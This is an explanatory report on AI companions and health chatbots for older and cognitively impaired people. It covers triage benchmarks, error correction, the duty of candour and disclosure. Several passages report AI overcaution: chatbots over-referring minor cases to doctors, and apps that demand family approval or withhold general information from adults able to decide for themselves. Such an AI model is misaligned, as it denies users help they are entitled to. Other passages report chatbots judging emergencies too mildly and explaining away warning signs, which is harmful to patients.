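New York's Office for the Aging gives ElliQ to older residents for free. By July 2024 it had handed out roughly 900 devices, at a cost of about $700,000 a year, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024).

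The programme's best-known result is much weaker than it sounds. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) and LeadingAge both repeated a claim by the Office and the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, of "a 95% reduction in loneliness". But The Star cites a report from the Office in which 95% of users called the robots helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being. Users could find a robot helpful even if their loneliness fell only slightly. Both versions come from organisations that run or sell the programme, as does the figure of more than 30 interactions a day. None of these numbers measures how often ElliQ got help to someone who needed it.

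Publicity can also make a device's limits unclear before a user switches it on. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors, but ElliQ isn’t one-size-fits-all* (2023) said that ElliQ can do many of the things a caregiver would, such as taking blood pressure and measuring heart rate. This is a reporter's description, not a test result, but a listener could easily conclude that ElliQ would notice a heart attack.

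Hyodol is more widely used, with around 14,500 dolls in use in South Korea, according to its maker's figure in Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*. The maker has also reported that 73% of recipients keep using theirs. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) calls the dolls "a first line of defense" for busy caretakers and says they notify relatives when their sensors detect an emergency.

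From 2020, the field researchers attended staff training and home installations and interviewed users, caregivers and company staff. At one installation, a company employee told Sun-Oak, a woman in her eighties, that holding and patting the doll might help prevent dementia and hearing loss. The published dialogue from her first session covers songs, a game about childhood memories and which ear to press, but not what the doll would do if she fell. At another house, a son worried that the medicine alarm would ring endlessly, and the employee reassured him that "the doll just talks". The son learned about the monitoring when he then got access to the app.

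The installers had reason to dwell on the songs, because the company had trained them to build enthusiasm for the doll. A recipient who dislikes the doll will put it away. Explaining on the same visit that the doll might miss a fall works against that training, so someone who doesn't work for the company should probably explain the limits.

Users understood the doll in different ways. Eun-Jeong, who is 84, comforted it when it said it had had a nightmare, though she knew its mouth was stitched and the voice came from a device inside. People more at ease with technology knew that caregivers were monitoring them through it. One man recorded the message "I want to die today" on his doll and went out. Social workers and caregivers didn't hear it until the next day, which would have been too late if he had meant it. They rang, got no answer and rushed to his home, but he was out feeding the pigeons.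 A social worker thought he had used the doll to get the attention of staff who were too busy to talk to him.

*The Robotic Multi-Care Network* describes several other gaps that a recipient would have little chance of noticing:

- The doll uploads data every ten minutes and doesn't respond to the user while it does so.
- Some caregivers get alerts after working hours because they haven't switched them off. The researchers count this as a burden on staff, but it also means that an alert at night may go to someone who is off duty, or to a phone with alerts disabled.
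- Government funding usually lasts two fiscal years. If nobody finds more money, the recipient may keep a doll that looks the same as before but is no longer connected to anyone.

The last gap shows why a scope statement needs updating. "I'll tell your caregiver if you stop moving" could be true when the system is installed and false two years later. The researchers describe these problems but don't count them, so we don't know how common they are.

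### How well chatbots recognise emergencies

A health chatbot has to recognise from a description, without sensor data, when someone needs urgent care. Three tests published in 2026 measured how often chatbots recommend less urgent care than the person needs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without test results, and varied details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The 51.6% failure rate that AARP cites comes from the only two scenarios that were clear emergencies, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

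*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on the same emergencies, varying how the patient described the problem and how the model had to answer. The models were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of which described emergencies, to three chatbots in July. Lung specialists graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

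| System | How it answered | Emergencies judged too mildly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Exam-style, with a letter | 51.6% | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
| Six general models | Exam-style, with a letter | 16.7% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Six general models | Patient's wording, letter only | 20.8% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Six general models | Patient's wording, ordinary prose | 50.0% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
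| ChatGPT-5.5 | Ordinary prose | 8% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Ordinary prose | 16% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Grok 4.1 | Ordinary prose | 22% | Xiao and colleagues |

Of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses, 28 were the asthma case, so the first figure does not mean that it misses half of all emergencies. A doctor working with Fraile Navarro also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go straight to an emergency department. In an extra test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers. Its mistakes on asthma are still worrying, because it sometimes named the sign of failing breathing and then explained it away.

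The 50% figure for prose answers also needs cautious reading, because every answer behind it counted as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", although most told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if something got worse. The test by Xiao and colleagues is a better guide to ordinary use, since specialists graded the whole answer. It suggests that current chatbots recognise most breathing emergencies but miss enough that nobody should rely on a chatbot to rule one out. Developers release new versions every few months, so the exact rates will soon be out of date.

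Xiao and colleagues also repeated every question about ten days later. Grok 4.1's advice was clinically consistent for 84.7% of questions and ChatGPT-5.5's for 94%. Someone who forgets the first answer and asks again may get different advice.

### When the limit lies in the exchange

Good advice does not always improve people's decisions. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 German adults read a real patient's description of symptoms and decided whether it called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and answered again.

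The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. Ada on its own had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, so users' decisions were still less accurate than Ada's. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found that language models on their own were 58% to 76% accurate across studies. People who read ChatGPT's advice scored below that range, though the review's studies used different cases.

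ChatGPT made people more cautious. The share who correctly recognised an emergency rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but so few participants had an emergency case that this could be chance. The share who correctly recognised a problem they could treat themselves fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. In separate interviews, some people said a long list of possible illnesses had confused them, so they decided to see a doctor quickly.

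The trial ran in March 2024, with much older models than today's, and the participants were about 31 on average. They also saw a finished answer to a prompt the researchers had written. Real users have to describe their own symptoms first, which adds another chance for error. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 participants worried that they would leave out a detail that would change the answer, and Margaret could do so without knowing it.

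What users repeat from other people can also affect a system's advice. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a line in which friends or relatives played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% without the line. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

A telephone nurse asks about missing details, but chatbots often don't. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that revealed the patient's symptoms in stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Most of the other answers recommended some form of care too early. The cases were tidied-up reconstructions, and real patients are probably harder to question.

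When ChatGPT-5.5 did ask questions, it could leave them until the end of a long answer. Told only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", it advised the user to sit down, listed a dozen warning signs that would call for an ambulance, and listed common causes before asking anything. One of the warning signs was confusion, which a confused person would struggle to check for. "Sit down. Can you speak and move both arms normally?" would be a better start for Margaret, although it checks for fewer dangers.

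The same problem affects the prose answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues defend. By their count, 60% of the answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or watch for. For diabetic ketoacidosis, the usual advice was to test glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or the patient couldn't test. The doctor who reviewed a sample found this appropriate and safe, which it is for an alert adult with a meter. Someone with dementia would have to do the test, remember the threshold, compare the result with it and act on the answer. The consent research found that comparing options and foreseeing consequences were among the tasks people with Alzheimer's disease did worst. For such users the chatbot should ask for one fact, wait for the reply and make the comparison itself, and it should treat silence as a reason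 to call someone.

### AI-Care: a narrow system that asks

In *AI-Care*, Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a voice and text chatbot they built for people with Alzheimer's disease. It manages calendars, reminders and to-do lists, but can't make medical or treatment decisions. It takes facts about medicines and allergies from records that a caregiver has verified, and neither the user nor the chatbot can change those records in conversation.

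The software checks each request against these limits before it plans an action, while it collects the details, and just before it changes anything. For example, if a user with a recorded nut allergy asked it to put peanut butter on her shopping list, the second check could block the peanut butter even though the software is normally allowed to add items to the list.

When a request is incomplete, AI-Care asks for one missing detail at a time. If a user says "put the doctor in my calendar", the system would ask which day, then what time. If two existing appointments match, it reads out a numbered list and waits. It stores the unfinished task, so if the user changes the subject, it can deal with the new request and return to the old one without her having to remember where she was. The prototype also avoids strict time limits on replies, which suits people who need longer to find a word.

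Four women with mild to moderate dementia and an average age of 84 tried the system. Each was able to add a to-do item and a calendar entry and check her allergy list. They rated the system 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.5 for competence, and wanted it added to the care platform they already used.

That result is encouraging for the clarification turns, but it is little evidence of how well the chatbot handles requests beyond its limits, because none of the three tasks required a refusal. The researchers also set the tasks and tested the chatbot separately from the platform. They warn that its narrow scope may confuse people who are used to other voice assistants. For example, a woman who has asked Alexa about the weather for years may not understand why this chatbot can't answer the same question.

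AI-Care also logs the requests it rejects so that people can review them later. The log would help Margaret's daughter spot a pattern over a month, but the system would have to contact her tonight to settle the question about a second dose.

### When "ask your doctor" is the wrong answer

The case for referring users freely is that a missed emergency can kill, whereas an unnecessary appointment mostly wastes time and money. This argument is stronger for cognitively vulnerable users, who may describe their symptoms badly and forget to mention that the symptoms have got worse. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health advise people with chest pain, shortness of breath, severe allergic reactions or changes in mental status to seek care directly and not rely solely on a chatbot. For those symptoms, a referral is right even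 if many cases turn out to be harmless.

Unnecessary referrals for minor problems add up. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of its answers to cases that people could manage at home. One case was a 24-year-old man with a three-day sore throat and a barely raised temperature who could eat and drink normally. In 13 of 16 answers, it told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It never gave that advice when the case included a negative throat test and a normal blood count, but few people have those results at home.

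Models that miss fewer serious cases tend to refer more people who don't need professional care. In the test by Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with the short safety instruction missed 9.8% of urgent cases, the lowest rate of any model. But it recommended professional care in 56.9% of cases where it should have asked a question or suggested self-care. Gemini Pro did that in 14.6%, but failed to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the cases that needed it. Developers have to choose between these errors partly based on who their users are. For a medication assistant in the home of someone with dementia, I would accept more unnecessary calls than for a general chatbot, provided somebody has agreed to answer them.

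A referral also assumes that the user can reach a doctor. At ten past nine Margaret's surgery is closed. *SIM-UT* (2026), a paper on testing health chatbots that run on WhatsApp, describes users who struggle with the cost of care and access to it, and who ask for things outside the chatbot's scope. Users who can't get care can't act on "See your doctor". People may also disregard the advice when it sounds automatic, and constant referral can make them resentful. One of Kopka's interviewees described his symptoms to ChatGPT in detail and was told to make an appointment, which he complained was the kind of thing one would write in a guide.

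A referral is more useful if the chatbot tells the user whom to contact, how soon, and what to do until then. "Ring the pharmacy when it opens at nine, and leave tonight's tablets in the box" covers all three, but leaving the tablets is safe only if a clinician has already approved missing a dose of that medicine. When the question is minor, the chatbot should answer it and name the one change that would make it worth calling someone.

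### A handover from symptom to reply

Suppose the hospital gives the man recovering from surgery a chatbot that can make phone calls. Before he goes home, he and the ward staff agree whom it should contact. At eleven that night, his dressing is wet.

1. He types that the dressing is soaked and asks if that is normal. Bleeding is on the chatbot's list of handover topics, so it doesn't try to estimate whether this bleeding is harmless.
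2. It replies: "I can't judge bleeding. Press a clean towel on the dressing. Do you feel faint?" If he says yes, or doesn't reply within a minute, it calls the emergency number.
3. He says no. It tells him, "I'm ringing the ward. Keep pressing." It doesn't promise that help is coming, because nobody has answered yet.
4. The call goes to voicemail. The chatbot treats this as no answer, tells him so and rings the on-call doctor. If that call fails too, it rings the emergency number.
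5. The doctor picks up. The chatbot gives his name, the operation, the soaked dressing and the painkillers he says he took at eight, and adds that it has not seen the wound.
6. It connects the two of them and stays on the line until both have spoken. Afterwards it keeps the doctor's instructions on his screen and asks him what he is going to do.

The order of the steps follows from the failures described above. The doll in South Korea stored a message that staff heard a day later, so step 4 does not count a recording as contact. The one-minute limit is a guess, and clinicians would have to set it for each kind of symptom. With a short limit, an ambulance will sometimes go to a user who has only stepped away, for example to find a towel.

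Many chatbots can't place calls. Such a chatbot should tell the user "I can't ring anyone for you", show a single phone number in large type and ask them to write back once someone has answered. If they don't, it can only prompt them again, and it can't tell whether they are talking to a nurse or have fallen asleep. A hospital that gives one to patients on strong painkillers should therefore arrange for a person to ring them on the first night.

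## Admitting errors and correcting them

A handover can stop a system from answering a question it shouldn't, but it comes too late if Margaret's assistant has already told her something false about her tablets. By the time anyone finds the mistake, she may have acted on the false claim, forgotten it or come to believe it.

### Three kinds of error

An assistant can mishear the user, give wrong information or fail to act. Each leaves different evidence.

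| Error | Example | What could reveal it | Why Margaret may not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | She says "I haven't had them" and the software records "I have had them" | Reading her answer back to her | "Lovely, all done" sounds like a normal reply |
| Wrong information | It tells her to take her evening tablets with lunch | Comparing its answers with the pharmacy's list | She asked because she didn't know |
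| Failure to act | The seven o'clock reminder never plays | A separate service that checks whether each reminder played | Nothing happens |

If nothing checks whether the reminder played, Margaret and her daughter Anna will find the full compartment the next morning and probably conclude that Margaret forgot. The assistant should tell them both, "My reminder didn't play last night."

Mishearing is easier to spot because users often react to it. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) treats repeated requests and requests for clarification as signs that a conversation is in difficulty. Margaret's repeated requests are ambiguous, because people with dementia also repeat questions they have forgotten asking. If she repeats herself at once, more slowly, the assistant has probably misheard her, but if she asks the same question ten minutes later, she has more likely forgotten the answer.

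### Breakdowns in seven homes

*It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-week study of seven people with mild cognitive impairment and their caregivers. At set times, a Google Home speaker asked whether they had taken their medicines. In 324 of 844 exchanges (38%), the speaker's reply didn't fit what the user expected or needed.

The most common problem, in 68% of breakdowns, was that the speaker couldn't recall earlier conversations. It failed to explain itself in 43%, used unhelpful or unnatural wording in 39% and lost track of the conversation in 21%. Some breakdowns fell into more than one category. The speaker was often working as designed when it disappointed people, so the 38% is not an error rate. Newer assistants can store past conversations, which should prevent many of these failures, but they still have to retrieve the right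 one.

One man asked a smart speaker whether he had taken his heart pill. The speaker said it wasn't sure and told him to try again, implying that rephrasing the question would get him an answer. Another man, asked about his medicines, said "probably" and that he would check with his wife. The speaker followed its script and offered to set a reminder, although he had given it a good reason to wait.

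People tried to repair these conversations by simplifying their words, repeating themselves, mentioning the pillbox or fetching someone else. Many attempts failed because the script didn't allow for them. Participants also couldn't correct a medication record after their first answer. One misheard "yes" would leave Margaret with a false record she couldn't change.

Some participants were reluctant to put all the blame on the speaker. One caregiver thought they just needed "the right words and timings". Others did blame it, including a man who objected to being told to say things differently. Mathur and colleagues illustrate the reluctance only with remarks from caregivers, which are weak evidence that people with impaired memory blame themselves. Some probably still do, because people who know their memory is failing can easily blame it for any mix-up. "I misheard you" is therefore better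 than "try again in a different way".

### Mishearing older speakers

*A Review of Challenges in Speech-based Conversational AI for Elderly Care* (2024) concluded that the speech systems of the time did not handle older people's speech well. Researchers put audio recorders in 15 older people's homes for *Situated Understanding of Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), because usage logs and later interviews miss much of how people react to errors. The study attributes the high number of errors partly to long sentences and hesitant speech. Speech recognition has probably improved since then, but a developer who reads only the software's transcripts could still miss the words it got wrong.

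Long pauses cause problems even when the software recognises every word. The interviewing agent that Breithaupt and colleagues tested on 30 adults with suspected dementia waited through up to five seconds of silence before speaking, and up to ten after questions that needed a longer answer. It still ended seven of the interviews because it mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop. A person can't correct this mistake once the conversation has ended, so an assistant should ask before ending a conversation about medicines.

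The same study compared two ways of instructing the agent. Fifteen people spoke to a version that received all of its roughly 30 topics at once, and fifteen to a version that received them one at a time. Both versions seldom misunderstood people. When they did, the first tended to continue with the script, while the second more often corrected the mistake. For example, when a participant objected to being asked about driving a second time, the second version agreed that they had already discussed it and recalled the details.

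The comparison of repairs is tentative because a language model labelled the conversations, and the two human checkers agreed only moderately on which misunderstandings went unrepaired. Participants' responses to the agent's summaries may be the more useful finding. Many participants began by speaking slowly and over-pronouncing their words, apparently to help the agent recognise their speech. They spoke more naturally after it briefly summarised what they had said or asked them to clarify it.

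*Helping the Helper* (2026) also supports checking the request first. GPT-4o asked older adults for missing details about their technology problems and rephrased their requests, which led to many more correct solutions than the original wording did. The study did not cover medicines or dementia, but an assistant could use the same method before it stores an answer. For example, it could ask Margaret "Have you had them, or are they still in the box?" because she may answer yes to "So you've had them?" just to be polite.

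A relative in the room may not correct what the patient says. In the interviews by Breithaupt and colleagues, some relatives went along with the patient's account even when they seemed to disagree, then gave the clinician a different one. Some said they hadn't wanted to upset the patient for an interview that nobody would use in their care. Anna therefore needs a way to correct the assistant when her mother isn't listening.

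### Why a correction may not last

Even if the assistant corrects itself and Margaret understands, she may later remember the false statement and forget that it was false. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, found this pattern in healthy older adults.

Researchers showed 32 people aged 71 to 86 and 32 aged 18 to 25 a series of health claims, such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel". A label of "true" or "false" followed each claim. Participants saw half of the claims once and half three times, always with the label. Either 30 minutes or three days later, they saw the claims again, mixed with new ones, and marked each as true, false or new. All the claims were true, because the researchers did not want to teach anyone false medical information.

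| Claims labelled false that people remembered as true | Labelled once | Labelled three times |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, after 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, after three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, after three days | 24% | 14% |

Repeating the warning that a claim was false helped older adults for half an hour but harmed them after three days. Skurnik and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of memory. Familiarity, the sense of having met a claim before, fades slowly. Memory for context, such as the word "false" on the screen, fades faster, especially in older people. When only familiarity is left, people tend to take the claim as true.

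A second experiment is closer to Margaret's situation. Some participants saw a claim twice with question marks and learned that it was false only on the third showing. Twenty minutes later, older adults called 35% of these claims true, compared with 24% of the claims they had seen only once, labeled false. Someone who repeatedly hears the wrong time for a dose before a single correction may have the same difficulty.

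People with Alzheimer's disease do worse still. *Misattribution Errors in Alzheimer's Disease* (Mitchell, Sullivan and colleagues, 2006) compared 16 patients with mild symptoms to 16 healthy people of the same age. Each person was asked to memorise 44 trivia statements labelled true or false. The two groups together later judged only 51% of the false statements correctly, and the patients did significantly worse than the healthy group, so they must have called more than half of the false statements true. The patients did about as well as the healthy group on the true statements, which suggests that Margaret would find "your tablets are at seven" easier to remember than "your tablets are not at lunchtime".

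### How far to trust the finding

Psychologists disagree about whether corrections backfire, and much of the disagreement is about what corrections are compared with. Skurnik and colleagues compared three warnings with one, and acknowledged that participants were told whether each claim was true or false. Their results therefore can't show that a correction is worse than no correction.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* uses the stricter definition of a backfire, in which a correction leaves people believing the falsehood more than they would have without it. It finds little evidence that this happens, and traces the only clear demonstration to an unpublished experiment with a flyer about the flu vaccine. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, then failed to reproduce another reported backfire.

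The closest recent test with older people had mixed results. In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues (2024) showed false headlines once or three times to 102 younger adults and 102 adults aged 65 to 75, then showed them the true versions. About two days later, both age groups remembered the true details better overall if they had seen the false headline three times. Noticing the conflict seems to have helped them store both versions together. But when they had forgotten that a headline had been corrected, the extra repetitions led to more errors. Kemp and colleagues expect that to happen more often in people with memory impairments.

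*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* notes that corrections weaken over time, and that most of the few studies reporting a backfire effect found it only after a week. The finding that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones is better supported. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes it as holding from age 5 to 80 and in clinical groups.

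For a user with a poor memory, these results support stating the correct fact and leaving out the false one. An AI system could tell Margaret, "Your evening tablets are at seven." If it said, "I said lunchtime, but that's wrong," it would repeat the wrong time, which she may then remember. Skurnik and colleagues themselves advise stressing what is true. This is a sensible precaution and takes almost no effort, but none of these studies tested it on an AI system's corrections to people with dementia, or tested whether the true fact should come first. The reason for putting it first is that Margaret may stop listening.

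The rule should not apply to Anna or a pharmacist. They can remember that a correction took place, and they need to know the wrong time to work out what Margaret may have done. The assistant also should not use the rule to hide its mistake. It can tell Margaret that it gave her a wrong time without repeating that time, but if she asks what it said, it should tell her.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

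After a mistake, a system can apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. Apologies have some support from older users. One man in the study by Mathur and colleagues liked how sweetly the speaker apologised, "like she genuinely feels sorry". Mathur and colleagues also cite research in which people generally preferred voice assistants that admitted errors and offered a way to recover. But the home study did not compare replies with and without an apology, and liking an apology doesn't show that the user learned the right dose time. The man's remark also points to a risk that an apology can suggest the speaker has feelings, when as far as anyone knows it has none. The system can avoid suggesting this by saying "I got that wrong", which still admits the mistake.

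Explaining an error is useful if it helps someone predict the next one. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which feedback about a system's limits and errors helped people avoid both over-relying on it and abandoning it. Anna could use the explanation "I mixed up two entries on the list" because she can check the other entries, but it wouldn't help Margaret, who would forget it.

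A promise not to repeat an error is honest only if someone has fixed the cause. A language model cannot keep the promise "I won't get it wrong again." It is better to say "Anna will check your tablets with you tonight," provided Anna has agreed.

An error can reduce trust even when it is corrected promptly. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some versions of the experiment overlooked an invalid course. Although everyone ended up with a correct schedule, people trusted the adviser less after an error and were less willing to use the adviser again. They also did not place extra trust in an AI assistant that visibly caught the mistake. A person made the error and the stakes were low, so the result may not apply to a medication assistant. If it does, a company that judges its product by trust ratings will have a reason not to disclose mistakes.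 But some loss of trust is appropriate, because Anna should rely less on an assistant that has given her mother a wrong dose time.

### The duty of candour

Medicine has rules for admitting mistakes that patients might never discover. In England, Regulation 20 imposes a duty of candour on care providers after an incident that meets a set threshold of harm. The provider must tell the patient as soon as reasonably practicable, apologise, give a true account of the known facts and say what further enquiries it will make. It must then follow up in writing. If the patient lacks capacity in the matter, the provider tells someone acting lawfully on their behalf.

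Doctors and nurses also have a professional duty that covers less serious incidents and includes explaining the likely effects on the patient. Together, the two duties require an account of what happened, what it means and what the staff will do about it.

The regulation applies to registered care providers, so it doesn't bind a company that only sells Margaret a speaker. The company could still adopt the same standard. Fear of being sued is a poor excuse for leaving out the apology, because under the Compensation Act 2006 an apology in England and Wales is not by itself an admission of negligence.

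When correcting an error with Margaret, the assistant should begin with what to do now, although a clinician would normally begin with what happened. The account of the mistake is the part she can most safely forget. If Margaret has agreed to share such information with Anna, the assistant can send Anna the full account. Writing is better than speech for this because Anna can show the message to a pharmacist.

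### A wrong dose time, found six hours later

Margaret's evening tablets are due at seven. At one in the afternoon she asks when to take them, and the assistant misreads the list and tells her to take them now, with lunch. Just before seven, the software checks the day's answers against the pharmacy's list and finds the mistake. She may already have taken tonight's tablets, and a reminder is about to prompt her to take more.

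1. **Stop the reminder.** The software holds it back before doing anything else. It doesn't rely on asking Margaret whether she took the tablets at lunch, because her answer would be weak evidence and the question would repeat the wrong time.
2. **Tell Margaret.** The assistant says, "Please leave your tablets in the box for now. I made a mistake about the time, and I'm ringing Anna." If she feels faint or unwell, it switches to the emergency handover.
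3. **Alert Anna.** It tells her: "At one o'clock I told your mother to take her evening tablets with lunch. They are due at seven. I don't know whether she took them. Please check every compartment, not just tonight's." If Anna doesn't answer, it tries the next agreed contact.
4. **Get advice on the dose.** Anna tells a pharmacist or the out-of-hours medical service what she found. They decide what Margaret should take tonight and whether tomorrow's doses need to change. The assistant passes on their instructions without adding its own.
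5. **Write it down.** The record contains the assistant's exact words at one o'clock, the correct time and its source, and how the software found the mistake. It also lists what Anna saw, who received the warning and when, and what the pharmacist advised.
6. **Alert the developer.** The same misreading may have given other people the wrong time.

The original answer should stay in the record, clearly marked as wrong, so that nobody can later deny the error. The developer also has to stop the assistant from using that answer as a source. Otherwise, software that searches past conversations could find "with your lunch" next week and repeat it to Margaret.

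A delivery receipt shows only that the message reached Anna's phone, so the assistant should wait for her to report what was in the pillbox. It can use teach-back to check what Margaret plans to do tonight, but her answer won't show what she will believe on Friday. For the next week, Anna or another caregiver should look in the box after lunch and again after seven. The choice of a week is a judgement, because Skurnik and colleagues tested delays of only up to three days, and older adults in their experiment were still remembering false claims as true at that point.

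Anna should also look around the kitchen for reminders. The families in the study by Mathur and colleagues tracked medicines with paper calendars, phone alarms and notes on the refrigerator. If Margaret wrote "tablets with lunch" on her calendar at one o'clock, the note will still be there after she has forgotten the correction.

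## Adjusting disclosure to the person and involving caregivers

When Margaret's assistant gave her the wrong dose time, it told her about the mistake in two short sentences and sent her daughter Anna the full account. This works only if the assistant knows that Margaret has trouble remembering, and if Margaret wants Anna involved and can rely on her.

### What 45 people experienced

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people aged 60 or over with diagnosed cognitive impairment: 22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe. All had recently used conversational apps, such as medical question-answering assistants, memory-training tools and chat companions. The researchers interviewed 31 of them. Doctors or relatives spoke for the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment.

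The researchers sorted what the apps did into five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Example | What users objected to |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Told a man with dizziness that it could have many causes and to contact a doctor | "Ask a doctor" when they only wanted a general idea |
| Human oversight embedding | Told a man to show its advice to his daughter and not decide alone | Needing approval for things they could decide themselves |
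| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Asked a man who had lost his medicine whether he had opened a certain drawer | Constant questions when they were tired |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | Broke off a long chat and suggested doing something else | Losing company that was easier to get than other people's |
| Risk transparency and control | Announced that it was recording | Not knowing what the announcement meant |

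Meng and colleagues describe the third mechanism as helping people take part in a decision, and the other four as protecting them, mostly by restricting the app or the user.

Some people took admissions of uncertainty well. The paper reports that the man with dizziness trusted the app more because it would not give him a definite answer. The strongest praise for "I'm not sure" came from a doctor, who worried that AI would put wrong information into patients' heads. A woman with mild impairment was less positive, and compared her diet app to a master who is uncertain about everything.

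Warnings could also change what people did without their understanding why. One woman who saw a pop-up telling her to leave a matter to her family told interviewers, "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway." A developer who looked only at her behaviour would count this warning as a success and overlook that someone who stops at every message she can't follow might also stop taking a medicine she needs.

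The man with dizziness accepted the app's uncertainty about his symptom, but he resented being sent to his family over decisions he could make himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Another man couldn't move a reminder because the app first had to recognise a second person's face. A woman with mild impairment complained that the extra steps, the involvement of relatives and the limits on chatting had together made it harder to do tasks she used to manage alone.

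### Why fewer complaints may not mean fewer problems

Almost everyone with mild impairment and many people with moderate impairment described tensions like these, but the tensions were nearly absent from the accounts of severe impairment. Meng and colleagues warn developers against concluding from this that tight restrictions suit people with severe impairment.

They offer several other explanations. People with more severe impairment used the apps less often and asked less of them. Caregivers pressed the buttons and chose between the options, so they dealt with the confusing parts. Some users may also have lost the ability to notice a restriction or object to it. One relative said of a woman with severe impairment, "She just does whatever she's told." However, a man with moderate impairment said that he would once have been angry, but that limited information now suited him. His answer supports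 restriction, because he could compare his past and present attitudes himself.

The study can't show which explanation is right for the 11 people with severe impairment, because none of them was interviewed. The researchers used the proxies' accounts only for behaviour a caregiver could observe. Doctors mostly saw patients in clinics, while relatives saw them at home, so the two groups could describe the same person differently. Anyone who judges a system by complaints or caregivers' satisfaction will tend to favour restrictions on the people least able to protest.

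The direct interviews have limits too. People with memory problems had to recall, in a single interview, how they had used an app, and the paper does not give the number of people who held each view. Doctors chose whom to approach. The interview guide also included prompts about refusals, confirmations and risk reminders, which resemble the five mechanisms. Meng and colleagues say they did not use the guide to code the answers, but the questions may still have shaped what people talked about. The study provides good evidence that these reactions occur, but only weak evidence of how common they are.

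### How a system could learn of an impairment

The simplest way for an AI system to learn that a user is cognitively vulnerable is for the user to say so, but many people have no diagnosis to report. Only 8% of older Americans with mild cognitive impairment have been diagnosed, according to *Listening for Alzheimer's clues*.

A caregiver who sets up the device often knows more about the person's impairment than the person does. The AD8 is a short questionnaire about changes in memory and judgement that either the person or someone close to them can answer. *Towards a Multidimensional Model of Neurocognitive Disorders (MOND Model)* summarises a meta-analysis of how well it detects mild cognitive impairment. When someone close answered, sensitivity (the share of impaired people it detected) was 80% and specificity (the share of unimpaired people it correctly ruled out) was 79%. When people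 answered for themselves, the figures were 57% and 71%.

The system could also infer impairment from speech. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) pooled the results of earlier studies and found 80% sensitivity and 77% specificity. A newer system, described in *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did better. It correctly classified 53 of 59 impaired speakers and 57 of 60 healthy ones from recordings of them describing a picture.

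Even with figures like these, a detector can wrongly flag many people when most users are unimpaired. Suppose that 1,000 people use an assistant and 100 of them are impaired. A detector with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of the 100 and misses 20. If its specificity is also 80%, it wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. In total it flags 260 people, of whom only 80, or 31%, are impaired. The table repeats this calculation for the published figures.

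| Method | Impaired people flagged, out of 100 | Unimpaired people flagged, out of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector (80% and 80%) | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Speech analysis, pooled studies | 80 | 207 | 28% |
| AD8, answered by someone close | 80 | 189 | 30% |
| AD8, answered by the user | 57 | 261 | 18% |
| Best picture-description system | 90 | 45 | 67% |

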